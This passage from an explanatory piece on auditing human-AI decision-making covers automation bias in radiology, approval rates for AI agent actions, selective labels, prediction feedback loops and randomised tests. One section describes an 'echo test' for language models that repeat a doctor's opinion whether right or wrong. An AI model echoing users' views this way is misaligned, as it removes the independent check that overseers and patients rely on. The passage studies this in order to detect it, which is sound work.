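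The formula for the minimum share of accepted errors applies here too. If only 98% of the requests were harmless, users who approved 99% of all requests must have approved at least half of the harmful ones. For its approval rate to be useful, a developer would therefore also have to publish how many requests independent reviewers judged harmful and how often users let the agent act without asking, since the rate doesn't include those actions.

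Mitchell and colleagues warn that weakened oversight can feed back into the AI, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a harmful command, that approval could mislead the next version, as the mark around a harmless scar did in the clinic.

### Operators who know what the clinic counts

People who know their employer monitors a number may change it without changing what it is meant to measure. He et al. considered this possibility because the company they studied had made merged pull requests its official target, which developers could have met by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They found that the additional pull requests were larger and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, so this kind of gaming probably wasn't the main cause. The target was still an incomplete measure because it counted the extra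 code but not the change in how people reviewed it.

Most of the signals in the clinic's logs would be easier to manipulate. A radiologist can leave a scan open without looking at it, click on every image, or change a few words of a draft. Overrides are the most dangerous measure to turn into a target. Suppose the clinic requires everyone to override at least 10% of recommendations, and Y complies by randomly rejecting 60 that she would otherwise have accepted. About 57 of those recommendations will be right and three wrong. Her agreement rate falls from 96% to 90%, which looks like greater independence, but the accuracy of her decisions falls from 92% to about 87%.

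Her discrimination also falls, from a d′ of 0.54 to about 0.3, so a clinic that measured it would see that the quota had done harm. Measures that use right answers are harder to game, because an operator can improve them only by accepting more good advice or rejecting more bad advice. The clinic can trust its other signals more if it uses them to find workflows that need attention, such as a shift with too many scans, and not to decide pay or promotion. Even discrimination can mislead if radiologists learn to recognise which cases someone will check and are careful only with those.

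## Statistical signals in outcomes and training data

To judge whether its radiologists' decisions were right, the clinic needs outcomes, such as biopsy results, or fresh judgements of the scans, in addition to logs. It can then measure how many errors the AI and the radiologists share, and check whether those errors have reached the training data. But hard cases and effective treatment can produce the same patterns as copying, so each signal needs a comparison that distinguishes between these causes.

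### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, other radiologists independently read a random sample of finished cases, including those where the AI and the original radiologist agreed. The clinic then scores the AI twice on the same scans, once against the recorded decisions and once against the reviewers' readings. Because the scans are the same, an easier mix of patients can't explain a gap between the two scores.

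Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 scans and read them all correctly. The AI is wrong on 100 scans, the final decision is wrong on 80, and both are wrong on 60.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The AI matches the recorded decision on the 880 scans where it and the radiologist are both right and, since there are only two possible answers, on the 60 where both are wrong. It therefore scores 94% against the record but 90% against the reviewers. The difference of 40 scans is the 60 shared errors, which raise the AI's score against the record, minus the 20 scans that only the radiologists got wrong, which lower it. If the radiologists alone had been wrong on 60 scans instead of 20, the two scores would have been equal despite the shared errors, so a clinic should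 count shared errors even when it finds no gap.

Reviewer error can also create a gap. Reviewers should get everything the original radiologist had except the AI's output, because she may have known, for example, that the patient had pneumonia last winter. If reviewers misread 2% of the 880 scans that both the AI and the radiologist got right, they will wrongly count about 18 of them as shared errors. The clinic can ask a second reviewer to read the apparent errors, mixed with a random selection of other scans so that the reviewer can't tell which ones are in dispute. If the clinic keeps the same reviewers and instructions, reviewer error is also a less likely explanation for a gap that widens over several months.

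All this is expensive, but the clinic has no cheaper alternative. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that purely observational data can't reveal biased labels, because a difference in the labels may reflect a real difference between patients. It suggests, among other things, analyzing a subset of the records more closely.

### Errors that the AI and the radiologists share

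If the AI's errors and the final errors were independent, they would coincide on 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 8 scans. The reviewers found 60. Copying may explain some of the other 52, but hard scans also produce overlap because both the AI and people are more likely to get them wrong.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans are hard, and the AI misreads 80 of those and 20 of the easy ones. Radiologists who never see the AI's output misread 70 of the hard scans and 10 of the easy ones. If the errors are independent within each group of scans, the AI and the radiologists will both be wrong on about 56 hard scans (80 × 70 / 100) and hardly any easy ones. That is only four fewer than the reviewers found, and it happens without any copying.

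The right comparison is therefore with the overlap on unaided decisions. The clinic can run the AI in the background on a holdout and send those scans for blind review too. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Errors with the AI | Errors without the AI (holdout) |
|---|---|---|
| On scans the AI got wrong | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| On scans the AI got right | 20 of 900 | 75 of 900 |
| All scans | 80 of 1,000 | 110 of 1,000 |

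Radiologists who saw the AI's output made 30 fewer errors overall but let through 25 of its mistakes that they would otherwise have caught. The second column accounts for hard cases, and mistakes by the reviewers should affect both columns about equally.

The clinic needs a large sample to distinguish copying from chance. With 100 AI errors in each group, the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 13 points. If the reviewers had checked only 200 scans per group, they would have seen about 20 AI errors in each, and the margin would have been about 30 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The comparison may also understate the AI's influence if the radiologists who read the holdout have already started to read scans the way the AI does.

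### Testing whether radiologists add information

A clinic can also look for evidence that its radiologists contribute something the AI lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. A doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still notice things that aren't in the algorithm's inputs, so comparing accuracy isn't enough.

They applied the test to patients who arrived at an emergency room with acute bleeding in the gut. A doctor has to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, helps with this decision. It uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can simply ask. The test has four steps:

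1. Pair patients who look alike to the algorithm, meaning that their nine characteristics are the same or nearly so.
2. Treat each admission as a forecast that the patient will have an adverse outcome and each discharge as a forecast that she won't, and count the doctors' errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two forecasts but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
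4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and calculate how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors used only the nine characteristics, the forecasts within a pair are interchangeable, and swapping them makes no difference on average. The null hypothesis, Y ⟂ Ŷ | X, is that once we know the characteristics X, the doctor's forecast Ŷ adds no information about the outcome Y. If the shuffled forecasts are almost always worse than the real ones, the doctors must have used something else. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do as well as the real forecasts, or the probability that the doctors could have done this well by luck.

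The data covered 3,617 patients at three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An adverse outcome was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of a discharge. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, so by this standard they were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, but it would have missed 3% of the patients with adverse outcomes, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

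Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs with identical characteristics, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, giving a p-value below 0.001. In the remaining pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, because the doctor had made the same decision about both patients or the patients had the same outcome. Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm limited to those nine characteristics could fully capture what the doctors knew.

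To test AI-assisted decisions, the clinic has to pair scans by the AI's output, because no two scans are identical and the procedure works poorly with data as detailed as images. The procedure does allow pairing cases by an algorithm's prediction alone, so the clinic would pair scans that received the same AI score and swap the radiologists' final decisions. A radiologist who copies every recommendation makes the same decision about both scans in a pair, so swapping them doesn't change her errors and the test can't reject the null hypothesis.

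However, failure to reject doesn't prove copying, because the sample may be too small. With 100 pairs, the emergency doctors' result was five harmful swaps and one helpful one, with a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 250 pairs, the p-value was 0.003. A radiologist who reads every scan herself will also fail the test if the AI already detects everything she can see.

The clinic can separate these explanations by running the same test, with the same number of pairs, on unaided decisions from the holdout. If harmful swaps far outnumber helpful ones in the holdout but not among the assisted decisions, the radiologists have knowledge that they stop using when the AI is present. If the two kinds of swap are balanced in both, copying isn't needed to explain the result. Passing the test doesn't rule out automation bias, because a radiologist may use her own judgement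 on some kinds of scan and copy the AI on others.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. This mattered less in the emergency room, because a different specialist usually decided on the urgent procedure and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. In the clinic, it could invalidate the test. If the outcome is a positive biopsy, only patients whom the radiologist calls back can have one. A radiologist who tossed a coin to decide which of two matching scans to call back would then appear to have expertise, because the patient she cleared would have no biopsy to show she was wrong. The clinic should instead use readings from the blind re-review as the outcome.

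### Loss of variety

Radiologists who defer to the same AI should agree with each other more often. The clinic can measure this without knowing the correct diagnoses by giving some scans to two radiologists, both with the AI's marks, and counting how often they disagree. In the earlier copying example, the AI is right on 80% of scans, radiologists are right on 85%, and their errors are independent. Two radiologists who never copy the AI then disagree on 25.5% of scans. If each copies on half the scans, they disagree on 20.9%, and if each copies on 90%, they disagree on 5.5%. Radiologists can therefore copy the AI often even when disagreement falls only slightly.

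Radiologists may agree with each other more often because they are copying the AI, or because they are right more often, perhaps after a training course or with the help of a good AI. Scans that the AI got wrong, according to blind reviewers, can help distinguish these explanations. On those scans, radiologists who have become better readers should agree on the right answer, whereas those who copy the AI will agree on its answer. Blind review can also help explain changes in training labels. If a rare diagnosis disappears from the reports, the clinic may have stopped seeing such patients, or its radiologists may have stopped recording it because the AI never suggests it. Blind labels for a sample of the same scans would show which explanation is correct.

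Conversations with chatbots provide much more data, but no record of the correct answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population becomes stuck on a false one. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence although it already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The estimates converge on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but not if it is greater. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to prevent convergence. Real people can check facts, and AI systems have sources of information other than their users,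 but it is unclear how far this counteracts the loop.

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They analysed 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They had a language model extract the concepts people mentioned, and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with similar concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of variety is

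lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T(u,v)|) / log|T|

where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |T(u,v)| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. The measure is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

On this measure, variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden bends in the trend on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, because most other influences on users change gradually. The trend in variety bent downwards at all three switches they could test, but at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch only two of their six measures showed a significant fall.

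### Changes that coincide with a new model

A new version can change who uses a system, or what they use it for, without changing anyone's ideas. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found that individual habits tended to persist even while the user population drifted towards the behaviour of its most active members. A similar shift in the population could reduce the total variety of messages. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures fell after version updates, but only two fell significantly, and the fall in the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07). This is the most relevant test of the hypothesis, and it provides modest support.

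Qiu and colleagues also assume that WildChat resembles general use of GPT models, since OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. They describe the data as free of self-selection, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) says that WildChat's users opted in, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* warns that findings from WildChat may not generalise to the average user.

Even if a new version did narrow what people talked about, it may not have learned to do this from them. OpenAI could have made the model's answers more uniform for unrelated reasons, and users' conversations would then have become more uniform too. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

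The clinic can answer this question more easily than outside researchers because it can control what its AI is trained on. It could ask the vendor to train two candidate models from the same starting point, one on all recent reports and one on labels from blind reviewers, and run both on a fixed set of scans. If only the model trained on reports repeats the old version's mistakes, the mistakes probably came from the reports. The two training sets would need to be the same size and cover similar scans, because a difference in either could also explain the result. A hospital group could also delay the new version at some sites to see whether a change there follows the release or something else that happened in the same month.

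### Outcomes that nobody observes

The clinic has biopsy results only for the patients it called back. Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, meaning that a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced the term and uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether he would fail to appear.

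In the earlier clinic example, 50 of 1,000 scans showed a tumour, the AI marked 40 of these, and the radiologists called back 42 of the 50 patients. Even if every biopsy gives the right answer, the other eight patients never have one, so their tumours are not confirmed. The AI marked 40 of the 42 confirmed tumours, so it appears to find 95% of tumours when it actually finds 80%.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. He could check an AI system's predictions against repayment records where the system was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because there had been no loan to repay.

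Unobserved outcomes can make comparisons of human and algorithmic errors very uncertain. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations of a risk score. In 943 hearings the judge didn't see the score. In 89 of these, the judge demanded cash bail although the score favoured release without a deposit. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved on the easier terms. If all of them would have offended, the score made 89 more errors than the judge in these cases. If none would have, it made 89 fewer. The difference between their total error counts can therefore vary by 178, or 19% of the 943 hearings.

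Retraining on selective labels can make a model much worse without any visible warning. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example that can be applied to a lender. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and the model has a single weight, so it can favour the small group only by marking down the large one. If the lender saw every outcome, retraining would set the weight to zero, its lowest permitted value, and treat the groups alike. But if the model starts with any preference for the small group, the lender makes loans only to that group. They all repay, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The lender then rejects 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its recorded repayment rate is 100%.

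A spotless record may simply mean that the rejected cases were bad risks or, in the clinic, that the cleared patients are healthy. Filling in the missing outcomes from similar cases won't settle this if the decision-maker used unrecorded information, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. Blinded reviewers can re-read a random sample of cleared scans, but with eight tumours among 943 scans, a sample of 300 would contain only two or three. The clinic could also check a cancer registry for cleared patients who received a diagnosis elsewhere.

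Differences between radiologists also provide evidence. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between decision-makers, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses them to train models as well as evaluate them. Suppose the clinic assigns scans at random to two groups of radiologists, and each group reads 10,000. The group that calls back more patients finds 480 tumours and the other finds 410. Since the two sets of scans should contain about the same number of tumours, the second group probably cleared around 70 patients whose tumours the first group would have found. Neither group's results include the tumours that both would miss.

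When outcomes are unknown, a developer can at least avoid assuming that they resemble the known ones. Valdrighi and colleagues set a plausible range for the probability of each unseen outcome and train the model against the worst case within that range. They prove that each updated model stays within a bounded distance of the model that would have been trained on complete data. That bound shrinks as the range narrows or as fewer outcomes are missing.

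### Treatment that changes the outcome

In other settings, everyone's outcome is visible, but the prediction has changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and steroids, and the better these work, the more the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

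Suppose the model predicts a 60% risk of shock for each of 100 patients, doctors treat them all, and 30 go into shock. These results fit two very different situations.

| | Accurate model, effective treatment | Exaggerating model, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would go into shock untreated | 60 | 30 |
| Cases that treatment prevents | 30 | 0 |
| Patients who go into shock | 30 | 30 |

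Recalibrating the model to match the results would be right for a hospital in the second situation, but in the first it would make the model stop giving useful warnings. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that a new Scottish risk score faced this problem, because family doctors could already see the previous version and might act on it.

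Withholding treatment can make a prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of this, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. The hospital can't tell from its own records whether ECMO would have saved any of them, but it could compare them with similar patients at hospitals that offered it.

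A change in measured accuracy doesn't show whether a model is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses models whose use harms some patients but which still rank patients well after deployment. It also finds that a fall in performance can be a sign that a model is helping.

Records of who received treatment, and when, can partly distinguish a model that overestimates risk from one whose warnings help prevent shock. If the treatment works, cases of shock should fall furthest below the predicted number where doctors follow the warnings most consistently. But doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make an effective treatment look useless. Leaving out treated patients doesn't solve the problem, since the untreated are mostly those with a low predicted risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*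 (2022) warns that leaving them out can cause false alarms.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain why passive data can't answer the question. Predictions depend on the patient, so people with high and low predictions would have different outcomes even if nobody ever saw the predictions. Their solution is to assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If the event happens to a share α₀ of people with one prediction and α₁ of those with the other, the number of cases needed in each group is about

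N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% takes about 21 cases per group, a fall from 30% to 25% about 610, and a fall from 30% to 29% about 16,000. These are minimum figures. At exactly this size, the expected result lies right at the limit of significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of α₀ and α₁ that need more cases than are available "regions of indistinguishability". A small hospital could easily be in one, and no hospital should give doctors random predictions of septic shock. It can, however, randomise which wards or teams use the real ones.

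## Randomised tests inside a live system

An organisation can often test whether a prediction changes what happens next by making a small random change, such as moving a risk score by two points or hiding the AI's mark on one scan in fifty. This is much less drastic than randomising whole wards.

Passive records rarely show whether the AI influenced a decision or the person reached the same conclusion independently. For example, a large shadow on a scan prompts both the AI's mark and the radiologist's callback, whether or not she looks at the mark. Similarly, a patient who is very ill today will probably still be ill tomorrow, so her risk scores on the two days will be similar even if nobody reads them. A random change to the system is unrelated to the patient's condition, so if later decisions or scores follow it more closely than chance would explain, the change must have influenced them.

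### Adding noise to predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents a test for feedback based on this principle. Its example is a search engine that predicts whether a result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine features the results it rates as most likely to be news, people click on them more, the prediction rises, and the engine features them even more.

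Engineers who knew that featuring was the only route could switch it off for a few searches and see whether the predictions changed. In a large company, though, many systems use one another's predictions, and nobody can list every route. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a hypothetical team whose model predicts whether a search is commercial, partly from the price of ad clicks. A second team hears about the model and uses it to fetch more ads for commercial searches. Competition among the extra ads raises click prices, and the model then rates the same searches as even more commercial.

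Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between two predictions for the same case:

feedback = next prediction, given what the system published today − next prediction if the system had never published anything

Engineers can observe only the first of these. Switching the predictor off would reveal the second, but other software may depend on it and have no sensible way to run without it. The method therefore leaves the predictor on and adds a small random number, called noise, to each prediction:

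1. Calculate today's prediction for each case, draw a random number, and publish the sum. Keep a record of both numbers, and let nobody else see the original prediction.
2. When the next predictions arrive, use all the cases to estimate what each one should be, given the original prediction.
3. Subtract this expected value from the actual next prediction, and fit a straight line that relates the remainder to the noise.

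The slope of the line is the feedback slope, β:

β = Cov(next prediction − expected next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies around its average. A slope of 0 means published predictions don't affect later ones. A slope of 0.3 means raising today's prediction by 10 points raises the next one by 3. If the same slope applies at every step, the prediction after that rises by 0.9 points and the effect keeps shrinking, whereas with a slope above 1 it would keep growing.

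The precision of the estimate depends on how large the injected noise is compared with the natural noise, the variation in the next prediction that today's can't explain. For n cases, with both kinds of noise expressed as standard deviations,

standard error of β ≈ natural noise / (injected noise × √n)

Suppose a hospital gives every patient a daily risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on the number of tests that doctors have ordered. A high score might prompt doctors to order more tests, which would raise the next score. To test for this feedback, the hospital tosses a coin for each patient and adds 2 points to the published score for heads or subtracts 2 for tails. The next day, the unadjusted scores average 41.2 in the heads group and 40.0 in the tails group. The coin toss created a 4-point difference in the published scores, so the feedback slope is 1.2/4 = 0.3.

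Whether this is more than chance depends on the noise and the number of patients:

| Natural noise | Injected noise | Patients | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.16 |

In the first row, a slope of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The third row shows the benefit of step 2. If today's score explains most of the variation in tomorrow's, the natural noise falls from 20 to 5, and 1,000 patients are enough to estimate the slope as between about 0.14 and 0.46. Halving the injected noise doubles the standard error, so the hospital would need four times as many patients for the same precision.

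Real feedback often isn't linear. For example, a search engine may feature a result only if its prediction passes a cut-off, so small changes in the prediction matter only near the cut-off. Wager and colleagues therefore extend the method to fit a curve with a sudden jump at a point the analyst chooses in advance.

They tested the method on a classifier from a working search engine, but simulated the feedback. They took about 100,000 records from the search engine's logs, trained the model on half of them, and used half a dozen rules to add feedback to the other half. A typical rule raised one of the model's inputs in the next period if that input was already high and the published prediction was above the cut-off. After five simulated periods, the estimated curve had roughly the right shape. The method also estimated the feedback correctly in six simpler simulations, including one with none.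 These results show that the method can measure a known kind of feedback loop, but not that the search engine had one.

Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with a true feedback slope of 0.3, and used the estimated slope to subtract the feedback from each new prediction. When the injected noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the corrections were erratic. At 1.3, the noise made the published predictions inaccurate from the start. A standard deviation of about 0.7 worked well, though that is a lot of noise when the natural random variation had a standard deviation of 1.

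The method assumes that feedback adds the same amount whatever the prediction would otherwise have been, although Wager and colleagues suspect that good and terrible search results respond differently to promotion. The rules in their own test broke this assumption, and the method still worked fairly well. It also assumes that only the latest published prediction matters, so it could miss an effect that builds up over weeks. The simple formula for the standard error treats cases as independent, but patients who compete for the same beds are not. If publishing any score at all raised everybody's next score by five points, the test would not detect it, because both groups would rise equally.

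Most importantly for the clinic, the model has to stay the same throughout the test. The method detects feedback loops that run through a model's inputs, but it is poorly suited to loops that run through retraining. Retraining spreads the effect of one altered label across the whole model, so the noise added for one patient would hardly affect her own next score.

### Holdouts and first judgements

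The noise test measures an effect on later predictions but doesn't show what the operator did in between. A holdout tests the operator's part of the loop, if the software records the recommendations it hides. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. If radiologists match 85% of hidden recommendations and 96% of visible ones, the first figure is how often they agree with the AI independently, and the 11-point difference is the AI's influence.

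Patients in a holdout lose whatever help the AI would have given. In the earlier example, radiologists made 80 errors per 1,000 scans with the AI and 110 without it, so a holdout of 1,000 scans would produce about 30 more wrong reports unless somebody caught them. But the holdout also gives the clinic reports that nobody copied from the AI's marks, which are cleaner labels for checking or retraining the model.

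A clinic can also test the AI's influence on radiologists by recording their judgement before and after they see its recommendation, then calculating the switching rate. Every patient still gets the AI's help, but radiologists have to spend time entering two answers.

A second look can change an answer even without advice. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who saw no other answer still changed about 4% of their own. The clinic can account for this by randomising what happens after the radiologist's first judgement. On half the scans she sees the AI's output, and on the other half she looks again before seeing it. The AI's influence is the difference between the two halves in how often she switches to its answer. To check whether committing to an answer makes her more stubborn, the clinic can also show the AI's output before she gives a first judgement on some scans and compare the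 final decisions.

A clinic could make independent first judgements routine. Berger and colleagues studied a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. They simulated the rule by combining existing judgements from their ten datasets, and it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, because it prevents people from copying the AI's errors but not from making the same errors independently.

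### Seeded cases and the airport precedent

With seeded cases, the clinic does not have to wait for its AI to make enough errors of its own. The cases test whether a radiologist rejects a false mark and whether she finds a tumour the AI did not mark.

Airports have used a similar method for many years. Security screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of baggage, but almost never see a real one. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a threat into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener finds it and tells the screener the result. Many airports also use the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener finds, to decide who needs more training (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must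 retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average hit rate for projected threats was 88%. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Since unrealistic threats should be easier to find, screeners would probably find fewer than 88% of real ones. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

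Threat image projection tests a screener's own search rather than her response to advice, so it is closer to seeding a tumour that the AI leaves unmarked than to adding a false mark. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that airports could prepare whole images and check their realism in advance, but only where the screener can't see the actual bag. A radiologist usually doesn't see the patient, so a clinic can insert a complete archived scan from someone whose diagnosis was confirmed by later tests. The clinic should use wrong recommendations that its AI really made, because a crude invented error would be too easy to catch.

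Seeded cases can also change the behaviour they measure, because people search differently when targets are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that nothing was there. They also raised fewer false alarms, so the change was partly because they were more willing to answer "no".

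Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe attempts to counter this effect with bursts of images, half of which contained a target. In one baggage experiment, bursts with feedback prevented the extra misses but produced more false alarms, leaving people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects about the same. This ability also improved in two later studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer. The effect of a burst faded within a few dozen images.

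Chen and Howe then tested whether seeded cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. Young adults without radiology training searched artificial images for a target that appeared on 4% of them. In the usual arrangement, two people checked each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person did the first check but also saw many seeded images, which raised the share with a target to 44%. Reviewers then checked the answers. People who saw seeded images took longer to answer that no target was present (22.8 seconds against 13.5). They found more targets and raised more false alarms, but neither of two experiments gave convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets apart from other images. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

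A clinic that wants to measure ordinary behaviour should therefore add few seeded errors. If its AI is wrong on 2% of scans and the clinic adds one seeded error per 200 scans, radiologists will see wrong recommendations on about 2.5% of scans, and they are unlikely to notice the difference. The number of seeded errors needed also depends on the alarm threshold, and each seeded scan takes as long to read as a real one.

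### The echo test

Seeded cases show how an operator responds to the AI. To test whether the AI adopts the operator's opinion within a single case, the clinic can give a language model the same case with and without that opinion. Lopez and colleagues did this with published hospital cases, and the clinic could repeat the test on its own records.

This comparison excludes mistakes the model would have made without the doctor's opinion, whereas error carryover alone includes them. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects an old infection in each of 200 cases. The model suggests an old infection in 12 cases when it sees only the scan and notes, and in 42 when it also sees the doctor's opinion. The opinion therefore accounts for 30 additional mistakes, or 15% of the 200 cases. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the clinic should run each case several times with the opinion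 and several times without it.

The test should also include correct opinions. These help distinguish a model that uses the doctor's knowledge, changing its answer only for good reasons, from one that repeats her view whether it is right or wrong and so adds no independent check. To run this test, the clinic needs to keep facts and opinions apart. "The patient had pneumonia last winter" belongs in both versions, while "this looks like an old infection" belongs only in the version that includes the doctor's opinion.

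The clinic can run the echo test on stored cases, without involving patients and using doctors' time only for the answer key. The test measures whether the software echoes a doctor's opinion, but not whether the echo affects her decisions. To measure that effect, the clinic could randomly choose live cases in which the software leaves the doctor's opinion out of the prompt, then compare her final decisions in those cases with her decisions in the others. Some patients would lose the benefit of software advice informed by a correct opinion.

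### Why one trial may not be enough

The influence of algorithmic advice may grow or fade between the first week of a trial and the sixth month. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such advice and found that only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the search, screening and data extraction, and one researcher corrected the extracted data.

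Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each a comparison between people with different histories. Suppose a hospital group measures the accuracy of four groups of radiologists on the same day:

| Experience with the AI | AI's output today | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 88% |
| None | Shown for the first time | 92% |
| Six months | Shown | 91% |
| Six months | Hidden | 85% |

The immediate effect is the benefit of seeing the AI's output for the first time, here 92 − 88 = 4 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, here 91 − 92 = −1. They add up to the global effect of 3 points, which compares constant use with no use. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Here it is 85 − 88 = −3, which would suggest that the radiologists have lost some skill.

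A trial on the first day would show a benefit of 4 points and miss both the growing reliance and the lost skill. A holdout among the experienced radiologists would be even more misleading. It would show a benefit of 6 points (91% against 85%), twice the AI's real benefit, because the radiologists now do worse without the AI than they used to.

Randomising case by case over a longer period doesn't solve the problem, because each person then works with the AI only part of the time. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and constant use gradually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. If a trial shows them the AI's output on a random half of cases, their agreement grows by only about 10 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, switching to the AI's answer is an improvement in 80% of cases and a mistake in 20%, so the trial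 understates the AI's benefit by 6 points of accuracy because it misses the other 10 points of agreement.

Automation bias makes the AI more useful in this model because the model treats people's agreement with the AI as unrelated to whether it is right. A skilled radiologist who used to catch the AI's errors would lose accuracy as she became more deferential, and the same trial would then overstate the AI's benefit. The trial also overstates the benefit in a second model, where people tire of wrong alerts and start to ignore the AI.

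Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises people instead of cases. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. At any point in the trial, the hospital can then compare new users, long-term users, people who have just stopped and people who never started. If accuracy drops with use, the hospital can check which cases it dropped on. A drop on cases the AI got wrong suggests that people are deferring to the AI more, while a drop on cases it got right suggests that they have begun to ignore it.

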